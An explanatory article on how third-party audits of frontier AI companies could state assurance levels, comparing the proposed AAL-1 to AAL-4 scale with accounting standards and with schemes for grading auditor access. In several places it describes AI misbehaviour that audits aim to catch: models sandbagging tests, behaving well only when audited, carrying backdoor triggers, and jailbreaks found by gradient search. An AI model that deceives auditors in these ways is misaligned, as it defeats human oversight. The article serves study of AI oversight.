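# Levels of assurance in third-party audits of frontier AI

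## What an assurance level tells the reader of an audit

An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in the conclusion of an audit. Accountants routinely state one when they vouch for a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. In January 2026, researchers proposed four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The customers, insurers, investors and governments that rely on such an audit normally see the auditor's conclusion and little of the work behind it, so a stated level gives them some idea of how much work the auditor did.

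Suppose two auditors examine the same AI company and both report "no serious problem found". One spent three weeks sending test questions to the company's newest public model through its API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. The other spent a year inside the company, reading incident records, interviewing staff and checking what its computers were running. Suppose also that the company does have a serious problem, because its engineers use a more capable, unreleased model without the filters that customers get. The year-long audit might well have found this, but three weeks of API tests on the public model could not have. Both auditors reported truthfully, but a customer who reads only "no serious problem found" cannot tell which audit it came from.

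Suppose the reader sees a chance p that the company has a serious hidden problem, and let d be the chance that the audit finds the problem if it exists. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that a problem remains after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. To use invented numbers, let p be 20%, and let d be 30% for the three-week test and 90% for the year inside the company. A clean report then lowers the reader's estimate to about 15% after the three-week test and about 2.4% after the year inside, so the remaining risk differs by a factor of six even though the two reports have identical wording.

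### The terms

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026 by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, distinguishes audits from other kinds of assessment. An *evaluation* measures or describes a property of an AI system or of the organization that runs it, such as how often a model helps with a request for malware. *Verification* checks whether one specific claim is true, such as the figure a company gives for the computing power it spent on training. *Assessment* covers either or both. An *audit* is a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. For a *frontier AI audit*, the auditor must also be a third party and have deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. So a researcher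 who runs a benchmark on a public chatbot has assessed it but has not audited its maker.

A third party here is someone independent of the company under audit. Financial regulators have had to define independence precisely. *AS 1000* (2024), the general auditing standard of the PCAOB, the American board that oversees audits of public companies, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

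*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best available. An unchanged model therefore drops out of the category as others improve. A self-driving car doesn't qualify, however well it drives, because it does only one thing. Brundage and colleagues apply their scheme to companies that train frontier models or substantially extend what they can do, but not to firms that only build products on someone else's model. They also concentrate on models whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) private. When anyone can download the weights, getting access is a different and often smaller problem.

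### Why publication does not settle the matter

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should publish more, but that this would not make audits unnecessary. Some of what a reader would need should stay secret. For example, a detailed account of how a company's filters catch dangerous questions would also help people get past them. Developers already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models, which are their accounts of who might do what harm with a system and how. Other facts can't be learned from the public product, because the model in question runs only inside the company or goes to selected customers with fewer guardrails. Published test results rarely include the exact test conditions, or anything that would reveal whether somebody toned down a bad result. Much of the material also means little to non-experts.

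An audit gives an impartial expert access to confidential evidence that otherwise only people with an interest in the conclusion can see. Because the evidence stays confidential afterwards, readers cannot repeat the auditor's work and must take the conclusion on trust, but they can ask how much the auditor did to support it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have settled definitions of assurance levels. The fullest account is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets international standards for the profession. The IAASB recognizes two levels. An auditor who gives *reasonable assurance* has reduced the risk of wrongly passing a materially false statement (roughly, one false enough to matter to the people relying on it) to an acceptably low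 level. An auditor who gives *limited assurance* accepts a higher risk and does less work, but still enough to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

In a limited engagement, the auditor does less work. They may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff and comparisons between figures, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. If a number looks odd, the auditor may accept a sensible explanation from staff. At an AI company, this is roughly like asking an engineer whether a safety filter was running in March instead of going through the March logs.

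The two levels are also worded differently. For reasonable assurance, IAASB offers the model wording "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor writes that, on the basis of the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity did not comply. Unlike the positive wording, which is a claim about the company, the negative wording, taken strictly, is a claim about the auditor and would be just as true if he had looked in the wrong place. "No serious problem found" is also negative wording. The auditor who spent a year inside the company was probably entitled to state a stronger conclusion, and her weaker wording deprives the reader of most of the value of that year's work.

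The IAASB requires the auditor in a limited engagement to state that the procedures were less extensive and that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable engagement would have given, so readers don't have to infer this from a double negative. The auditor ordinarily also describes the work in more detail, because limited assurance ranges from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable, and readers need the description to tell where in that range a report falls. At either level, an auditor who could not get the necessary evidence may not simply report having found nothing, and must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

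Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. Auditors test samples, internal controls have limits, most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and the work requires judgment throughout. PCAOB describes the result as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". A percentage would be more useful to the reader, but IAASB holds that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification. It does divide the risk into two parts, similar to those in the calculation above: the chance that a false statement arises and the company's own controls miss it, which the auditor does not directly influence, and the chance that the auditor also misses it, which the auditor does. More work raises d, but no one can say to what figure.

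### Error, fraud and the expectations gap

A company can make a false statement by mistake or on purpose, and the methods that expose mistakes may not expose lies. IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An engineer who copies the wrong test score into a safety report has made an error. A manager who knowingly gives the auditor a safer version of the model than the one customers use is deceiving the auditor, even though both acts may put the same false sentence in the final report.

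Auditors can find honest mistakes by sampling and recalculating, but a company that wants to deceive them can alter the evidence they check. IAASB warns that procedures effective against error may not be effective against fraud, and that fraud by management is harder to detect than fraud by employees, since managers can often alter records and override the controls that would catch their subordinates. *Written representations*, which are formal statements by the company that something is so, have the same weakness. IAASB requires auditors to request one stating that the company has handed over all the relevant information it is aware of. Having to sign it may prompt a careful employee to go back and find a forgotten file, but a dishonest employee will sign it anyway.

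Financial auditors undertake to obtain reasonable assurance against material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, though the IAASB concedes that they are more likely to miss fraud. Brundage and colleagues build the distinction between error and deception into their scale, which is probably more informative for AI. Audits at their two lower levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, while audits at the two upper levels also aim to catch deception. A reader who knows the level therefore knows something about how far the auditor relied on the company's honesty.

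The public tends to assume that auditors have ruled out fraud. Accountants call the mismatch the *expectations gap*, and in IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a discussion paper issued in 2020, the board's staff describe it as the difference between what users expect from an audit and what an audit really is. The concept is decades old and returns with every large scandal. The staff list, among others, Toshiba, which overstated its operating profits by more than $1.2 billion in a scandal that ran for seven years, and Steinhoff, a South African company where investigators uncovered billions of dollars in fictitious or irregular transactions. (Enron and Wirecard are as famous, partly as failures of auditor independence.)

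There is still disagreement about who is to blame for the gap. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, whose 2019 analysis FRAS Canada summarizes, divided it into a knowledge gap, a performance gap and an evolution gap: roughly, the public misunderstands what auditors do, auditors fall short of their own standards, and the standards fall short of what the public wants. CAQ (2021), an American body that speaks for the audit profession, held that the knowledge gap is most often responsible, an answer that suits auditors. The standard-setter IAASB (2025) nonetheless cited global scrutiny and concern about the auditor's role when it announced its revised fraud standard, and promised clearer duties and more transparency in auditors' reports. The standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

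AI audits have the same problem, without decades of practice behind them. A customer who learns that outside experts have "audited" a model may well conclude that it is safe, when the experts meant that they had tested one version for a few weeks and relied on the company's statements for the rest.

### What the January 2026 proposal grades

An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how good the company's safeguards are. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Accountants make the same distinction, since an auditor who has gathered ample evidence may use it to issue an adverse conclusion. A company with excellent safeguards might have had only a brief, low-level audit.

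In practice, though, readers will find it hard to avoid confusing an audit's assurance level with its verdict. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favorable findings as their examples, reasoning that the auditor and company work together and the company may get the chance to fix problems before publication. If audits do run that way, published reports with high assurance levels will tend to be favorable, and readers will learn to associate the two.

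The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are AAL-1 (limited), AAL-2 (moderate), AAL-3 (high) and AAL-4 (very high). They come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after working at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans pilot audits, but auditing is not its main aim. He writes that no single donor provides most of its money. Several AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered it free API credits for their models.

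The paper has more than forty authors, from universities, policy institutes and organizations that test AI systems, but it is not a consensus statement. According to a note on the title page, each author contributed substantially to one or more sections, but authorship does not imply that anyone except Brundage, the corresponding author, endorses every claim, or that their employers do. Some of those employers would gain if audits became common. METR and Apollo Research evaluate AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the authors work, is also among AVERI's funders. None of this counts against the arguments, but the scale is a proposal by experts with a stake in auditing, and no standard-setting body comparable to IAASB backs it.

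Assurance levels differ mainly in how much non-public information the auditor can access, how long the audit lasts, and how much it covers, from a single AI system to the whole company. The three-week tester and the auditor who stayed a year differed in all three.

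## The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) is a grade for a whole audit. Brundage and colleagues describe how confident the auditor should be at the end of an audit at each of the four levels, and what work would normally justify that confidence. Each level adds to the access given at the level below, so an auditor at AAL-3 can see everything that an auditor at AAL-2 can.

A few terms in the table need defining. *Red-teaming* is attacking a system to find out how it fails. A model is *sandbagging* if it scores lower on a test than it could, for instance because a high score would trigger restrictions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Compute accounting* is tracking how a company used its computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures.

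| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Estimated cost | Readiness, as stated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, in several versions; a few internal documents and signed statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some internal workings of key systems; log samples; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's own tests; longer red-teaming; checks for sandbagging | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
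| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; compute accounting; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; facilities and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

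The dates for the two upper levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. The cost estimates come "with very high uncertainty". For comparison, AVERI, the institute behind the proposal, wants $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year. An audit firm's costs may be quite different, but at that rate an AAL-1 audit costs about as much as one person for a year, and $5 million a year pays for about eleven people. That seems very few for AAL-4, which needs several separate teams and a good deal of new equipment, so the estimate for that level is probably too low.

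We can compare the four levels by applying each to the same claim. A hypothetical company says that its new model gives no reliable help with novel cyberattacks, and that it released the model only after the model had passed the company's release check. This claim covers both what the model can do and what the company did.

### AAL-1: a few weeks with one system

An AAL-1 auditor sends questions through the API to several versions of the model, possibly including earlier *checkpoints* (copies saved during training). They see the model's answers, its written-out reasoning and its *logits*, the raw scores it uses to choose each next word. They can also switch off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. They learn much less about the company. They get an organization chart, a list of key staff, an overview of the safeguards and some signed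 statements about how the company trained the model, and they interview a few people about who reports to whom.

To test the claim about cyberattacks, the auditor runs a private set of hacking problems with the classifiers off. If the model writes working exploit code whenever someone asks, three weeks is enough time to find out. If it doesn't, the auditor can write a conclusion like the example Brundage and colleagues give for this level, that in three weeks of API access "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants use the same negative wording for limited assurance, and it calls for the same caution here. Some capabilities appear only after skilled prompting or a little extra training, and an AAL-1 audit can't detect those.

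The auditor's evidence for the release check is the company's written policy and its statements. The auditor would notice if there were no policy, or if other documents clearly contradicted it, but would probably not notice if staff had skipped the check, because at this level auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. The paper lists gaps between paperwork and practice among the things AAL-1 cannot detect, along with undisclosed systems, undisclosed training runs and any intentional concealment.

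The conclusion also goes out of date quickly, and readers can infer little from it about the company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing apart from the one system. Still, an outsider who runs private tests with the filters off learns something that no one could have learned from the company's own press release.

### AAL-2: months of direct evidence

At AAL-2 the auditor still reads what the company has written but no longer bases its conclusion on it. The audit takes at least months and covers one or more systems as well as the company's broader practices. The auditor has gray-box access, meaning access to the model's outputs and some of its internal workings, and can test the model with all safeguards removed. The company provides its unredacted safety case, samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it allocated computing power, and information about past incidents.

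For the claim about cyberattacks, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own cyber tests. This shows whether the company ran them as it said and whether it reported only the flattering results. The auditor's own red-teaming goes well beyond standard probes, and access to the model's internals helps them look for sandbagging. They also check whether the model behind the test API is the one customers use, which an AAL-1 auditor could do little to establish. They build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the deployed version.

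The evidence for the release check improves most. The auditor reads the release checklist, the log of concerns that staff escalated and the record of the final decision, then asks people in safety, security, policy and product what happened. The auditor might find, for example, that the model was released the day before its cyber tests finished. An AAL-1 auditor might not have seen either date. If everything is in order, the example conclusion for this level is that the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company followed its release gate for this deployment. An AAL-1 auditor would not have enough evidence to make such a positive statement.

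AAL-2 auditors assume that the parts they sampled resemble the parts they didn't, and that nobody is actively deceiving them. But somebody may have filled in the checklist after the release and backdated it, or a department the auditors did not sample may be using a copy of the model with extra training in hacking. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at this level would miss long-running concealment, undisclosed "shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud.

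They might well catch clumsier dishonesty, though. The list of things AAL-2 can detect includes cherry-picked test results, and a company that publishes only its best results often does so on purpose. So the boundary between catching errors and catching deception, which is meant to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3, is a bit blurred.

### AAL-3: years inside the company

An AAL-3 engagement lasts several years, and everything the company does is in scope by default. The lead auditor and a changing group of subcontractors have white-box access to all models, so they can see the weights, activations and architecture. They may examine any system, process or decision and interview anyone relevant, and they have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security.

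The auditor is now present when the company decides on the release, instead of reconstructing the decision afterwards. Backdating a checklist is much harder when the auditor has already been reading the safety team's messages. Automated monitoring continues after the release. If an engineer loosens a filter months later, the auditor should see it, and a big enough change automatically downgrades the certificate.

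Compute accounting addresses the worry about a secret hacking model. If the auditor can match nearly all of the company's computing power to known work, any training run that remains hidden must be small. In the example conclusion, the auditors can continuously see all major training runs and deployments, and "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". But giving an existing model further training in hacking can take far less computing power than building a new model, so such a run might stay below the threshold, depending on where it is set.

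Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true. At this level, the auditor has directly verified every material part of the safety case and of the company's security protocols. The conclusion still depends on trusting that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. A company could fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment or by colluding with several of the parties involved. Someone who had tampered with the chips before the company bought them could also fool the auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect that a very skeptical party, one who assumes that the company will take every chance to cheat, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

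### AAL-4: assurance for people who expect cheating

AAL-4 is for that skeptic. The auditing literature has no settled notion of very high assurance, so Brundage and colleagues borrowed one, which they call "treaty-grade", from arms control, where governments have to verify the conduct of rivals they don't trust. The obvious use would be to verify that the United States and China were both keeping to an agreement on basic AI safety and security, but Brundage and colleagues think a country might also need AAL-4 for domestic regulation if AI becomes dangerous enough.

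An AAL-4 auditor checks that the monitoring works. Chips supply cryptographically signed evidence of their identity and settings (*hardware attestation*), and any tampering with the company's logs leaves a trace. Auditors also take sample chips apart to look for tampering, which destroys the chips. Several teams with no shared dependencies independently verify the company's conduct, inspectors make unannounced visits, and insiders can earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computing power. Other experts try to fool the verification system.

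In the example conclusion, the hardware evidence and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". This conclusion covers the small hacking run that an AAL-3 auditor could have missed. The company would also have found it very hard to forge the records of the release check, since a forger would have to get past the logs, the inspectors and any colleague who wanted the bounty.

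The remaining risks are evasion techniques so new that even well-funded designers had not thought of them, and unknown flaws in cryptographic algorithms that experts have studied for years. According to the paper, AAL-4 auditors would notice a breach of any key assumption quickly, before it could do significant harm. That is a strong claim about a system that nobody has built, and the paper itself judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

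### Lies and unknowns

By AAL-4, faking the release check would take an extraordinarily clever fraud. The evidence that the model can't help with novel cyberattacks improves too, within limits. Auditors with deeper access can study the model's internals and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, so they are less likely to miss one. But if nobody in the industry yet knows how to bring out a particular ability, an honest company and a diligent auditor would both miss it, and more years inside the company might not help.

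The example conclusions reflect this, perhaps unintentionally. At AAL-2 and above, they cover tests the auditors repeated, training runs they counted and restrictions the company obeyed. None of them rules out the model helping with a novel attack. Brundage and colleagues concede that unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as people intend) remain a source of doubt at AAL-3. The upper levels therefore protect much better against lies than against problems nobody knows about.

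*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) summarizes the AALs alongside other assurance schemes and objects that none of them includes an audit of how well the people involved understand the systems. In the running example, an AAL-3 auditor can watch a manager sign the release check without learning whether the manager understood the cyber results. The methods for AAL-3 include interviews and reviews of safety culture, which might reveal this, but an auditor could follow the description of AAL-3 exactly and never test anyone's understanding. The omission would matter most where AI systems do much of the research, since staff would then be signing off on work that no person had done.

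### Who needs which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. A company that released such a system ten months ago would still qualify, even if it had released nothing since.

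AAL-1, the lowest level, requires more of companies than some coverage implied. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that it roughly matches the current state of outside testing, but the paper claims only that some very recent assessments reach it. A developer that had never let an outsider switch off its filters would have to change its practice to reach AAL-1.

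They leave open who should need AAL-3 or AAL-4, and when. In general, they think the level should rise with the harm a wrong conclusion could do and with the company's incentive to cut corners. They expect some AI systems to merit the highest levels as AI becomes more capable.

A higher level is worth its extra price if p(d₂ − d₁)L is greater than C₂ − C₁. Here p is again the chance that the company has a serious hidden problem, L is the loss that finding the problem would prevent, d₁ and d₂ are the chances of finding it at the lower and higher levels, and C₁ and C₂ are the prices of the two audits. Suppose p is 20% and the higher level raises the chance of detection from 30% to 60% (invented numbers). Moving from a $300,000 audit at AAL-1 to a $1 million audit at AAL-2 is then worth the money if L is more than about $12 million. A serious security failure at a leading AI company could easily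 cost more than that, so if such a company declines an AAL-2 audit, the fee is unlikely to be the real reason. More plausible reasons are the demands on its staff and the risk of exposing its secrets, which the estimate leaves out.

The audit criteria are also unsettled. The authors acknowledge that there is no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set for frontier AI, so two competent AAL-2 auditors could see the same evidence and disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The authors describe their account of the levels as a preliminary sketch, and they want the policy analysts who design a future oversight body to specify the levels more rigorously. The broad outline was unchanged in October 2026, when *Comprehension Audits* described four levels running from limited to very high assurance.

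### One number for three dimensions

In the table, the duration, access and breadth of an audit all increase together, but in real audits they may not. One auditor might get the model's weights, every internal document and interviews with anyone they like, but only for two weeks. Another might test a single public product through its API for two years. The first audit is far too short for AAL-2, which takes months at a minimum, and the second has far too little access, so on a strict reading both are AAL-1, and a customer who sees only that label can't tell which one took place. Yet the first auditor might well discover an unreleased hacking model, but would miss any change made after the two weeks. The second could notice every change to the public product without ever learning that the hacking model existed.

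The level could also be read more loosely, as depending on how confident the auditor is at the end. Brundage and colleagues give this reading some support, since they list only the "typical" access for each level and say that higher levels "tend to" require more. The auditor with two weeks and the weights could then argue for AAL-2. But this would let auditors grade their own work, and an auditor who wants to please a client has an incentive to grade generously. The level descriptions include no rule for such mixed cases.

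One level per company may also be too coarse. The paper suggests higher levels for the risks that worry people most, so a company could reasonably have an AAL-3 audit of its defenses against theft and an AAL-1 audit of its model's hacking ability. Calling it "an AAL-3 company" would then mislead customers about how thoroughly the model's hacking ability had been checked.

The case for a single number is that buyers and insurers want something short and can find the rest in the full audit report, which would contain the scope, any exclusions and the auditor's reasoning. But the public would get only a summary with the scope, the level and the conclusions, so they would have to rely mainly on the level to judge how long the auditor stayed and what the auditor saw. A simple remedy would be to print the duration, access and coverage next to the level, and to let the weakest of the three determine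 it. The fuller descriptions that accountants give of limited engagements serve the same purpose.

It is also unclear whether AAL-1 engagements should be called audits. The authors admit that these engagements would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. AAL-1 may not meet the authors' own definition either, because that definition requires deep access to non-public information and an AAL-1 auditor gets only a limited amount of it. *Comprehension Audits* treats deep access as starting at AAL-2.

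METR, which tests AI models, said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, partly because a non-disclosure agreement left it with neither the right nor the duty to disclose what it found. Longer or deeper access would not have solved this problem, because an evaluator who is not allowed to report a bad result cannot assure anyone outside the company.

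The paper's glossary equates AAL-2, officially named "moderate", with the accountants' *reasonable assurance*, which may be the most misleading name of all. Financial auditors are supposed to obtain reasonable assurance against fraud as well as error, whereas AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance in this respect. An insurer who relied on the glossary would trust an AAL-2 report more than they should.

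## Access to non-public information

An auditor can check only what the company lets them see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, where a *black-box* tester gives a program inputs and observes the outputs, while a *white-box* tester can also read the code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied these terms to AI audits and added its own, *outside-the-box* access, for information about a model that isn't in the model itself. Stephen Casper later co-wrote the AAL proposal, whose glossary also grades access to models as black-box, gray-box or white-box.

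### Four kinds of access

*Black-box access* means that the auditor can send the model any input and study the output. The auditor can refute the claim that a model won't write working exploit code with a single working example, but can't establish that no input would make the model write such code. Someone may have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger phrase that changes the model's behavior, and the auditor would have to guess the phrase.

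Even without a backdoor, a model that passes every test may still fail in use. If a model fails on a fraction f of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, so after 10,000 answers without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A product that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail about 300 times daily. The bound also holds only for requests like those the auditor sent.

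*Gray-box access* also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The auditor could then test the claim that the model gives one particular dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 tries by multiplying together the probabilities of each word in that answer. Testing the claim by sampling alone would take about 300,000 tries for each question. But a very low probability doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the company may only have trained it not to give the answer.

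*White-box access* covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The auditor can also train the model further, for example to test a company's claim that it removed the model's knowledge of nerve agents. If the knowledge comes back after a few training examples, the company had only hidden it. But the auditor can't learn from the weights who approved the release, or whether the company runs a second model that it never mentioned.

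*Outside-the-box access* covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor with this access can test a company's claim that it kept illegal images out of its training data. Casper and colleagues cite two outside reviews of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material missed by earlier checks. This access does not let the auditor test the model's behavior, and a model trained on clean data may still give dangerous answers.

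### The case against judging by outputs alone

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few summary documents. Some companies wanted to keep access limited. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

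An auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try them all. A company that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study the parts of the system separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous question, for example, the auditor never learns how the model behind the filter would have answered.

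White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can use the model's gradients to work out which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, make that change, and repeat, instead of trying prompts more or less at random. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found several ways around this. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as a gradient search on a different model with public weights, and the resulting prompts also worked on the closed models. This example supports the argument for white-box access only in part, because it also shows that a black-box auditor can sometimes get the benefits of white-box access by using another model.

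Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can compare the answers that liberals and conservatives get, but only for the questions the auditor thought of. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics and so can't be adjusting to them. (Or the classifier was a poor one. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are still imperfect.)

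Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favorable to black-box access. They argue that every audit should have at least this level of access because it yields concrete evidence about the audited system, works on any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. They don't settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

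But they also say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is harder to accept. The guarantee is reasonable for a credit-scoring program, which can't tell a test application from a real one, but a model that can tell the difference may behave well only during an audit.

### Models with the safeguards off

A model that refuses to write malware may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but have been trained to refuse. To find out which, an auditor needs both the version that customers use, with every safeguard in place, and a *helpful-only* version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Switching off the filters around the customer version isn't enough, because the model itself would still be trained to refuse.

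Suppose the customer version solves 2 out of 100 hacking problems and the helpful-only version solves 40. The model then has the ability, and customers are safe only as long as the safeguards hold. If both versions solve 2, the model probably can't do much harm even if a thief removes the safeguards. A company could truthfully report "2 out of 100" in either case, so an auditor who saw only the customer version could confirm the company's figure and still miss the main risk.

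Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety training. So if customers can fine-tune a model but an auditor can't, the auditor will miss what customers could turn it into.

Auditors may also want to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that this can help to distinguish a refusal or deliberately poor performance from a real limit on ability. An auditor learns much more when a model writes that it had better get the next question wrong than when it writes nothing suspicious, because what a model writes need not match how it reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations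 of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful to their actual reasoning.

### Logs, records and staff

Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of information that an auditor might use. Only seven are forms of access to the models and the systems that route requests between them. Most of the others concern the company, such as system logs, board minutes, approval emails, request tickets and the message threads in which staff raised concerns.

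Auditors can use logs to confirm that a safety filter was running, but not that it would have stopped a kind of attack that nobody tried. Approval emails and meeting notes can show whether anyone objected to a release and what happened next, though these records can't show that the objectors were wrong.

Interviews help the auditor interpret the documents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know how staff produced a document and what incentives its writers had, because this affects how far to trust it. For example, a policy might promise a thorough safety review before every release, but the reviewers might tell the auditor that they usually get one afternoon. Brundage and colleagues also list sitting in on meetings, following a piece of work through the company from start to finish, and talking casually with employees, who sometimes mention things they would leave out of a formal interview.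 Still, employees may hold back because they worry about their jobs, and a company that chooses which logs to hand over can choose the harmless ones.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and that someone independent should settle disputes quickly. Companies do have some good reasons to refuse. An evaluator with fine-tuning access learns which tricks get past the safeguards and could leak them. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

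More access doesn't always mean more security risk. According to Casper and colleagues, a company could probably share a small part of a model's weights without much danger, but certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone rebuild the model. They propose *de facto white-box access*, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. Secure enclaves and clean rooms could serve a similar purpose. They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so employees may carry more secrets to competitors than auditors would.

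### The same label for different access

Brundage and colleagues are inconsistent about where black-box access ends. Their table of levels gives an AAL-1 auditor "black-box API access" along with the model's chain of thought and logits, but their glossary lists chain of thought and logits as examples of gray-box access. The main text agrees with the glossary on logits, treating them as part of the deeper access that higher assurance will probably require.

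Other papers draw the lines in yet other places.

| Type of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box | Under "black-box" at AAL-1; gray-box in the glossary |
| Logits or output probabilities | Gray-box | Gray-box; white-box if access is full | Logits under "black-box" at AAL-1; gray-box in the glossary |
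| Fine-tuning | White-box | Gray-box on the auditor's own data; white-box if the auditor also sets the training objective | Not assigned to a box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Graded separately, as information about the model | White-box in the glossary |

Suppose two auditors each report an AAL-1 audit with black-box access. One saw only the model's answers, as the glossary's definition implies. The other also saw the model's reasoning and logits, as the table allows. Only the second could have noticed the model planning to fail a test, yet both auditors describe their access in the same words. The second auditor could also cite the glossary to claim gray-box access, and so appear to meet one of the conditions for AAL-2.

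Anyone comparing audits should therefore ignore labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" and ask for a list of what the auditor could see and do. Casper and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scheme in the same month as Brundage and colleagues, but theirs grades access and not the auditor's confidence. It covers external tests for dangerous capabilities and treats access to the model, information about the model and time separately. They wrote it partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

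Auditors can have three levels of access. AL1 gives black-box access to several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, and lets auditors see the chain of thought and turn the filters on or off. AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses. AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

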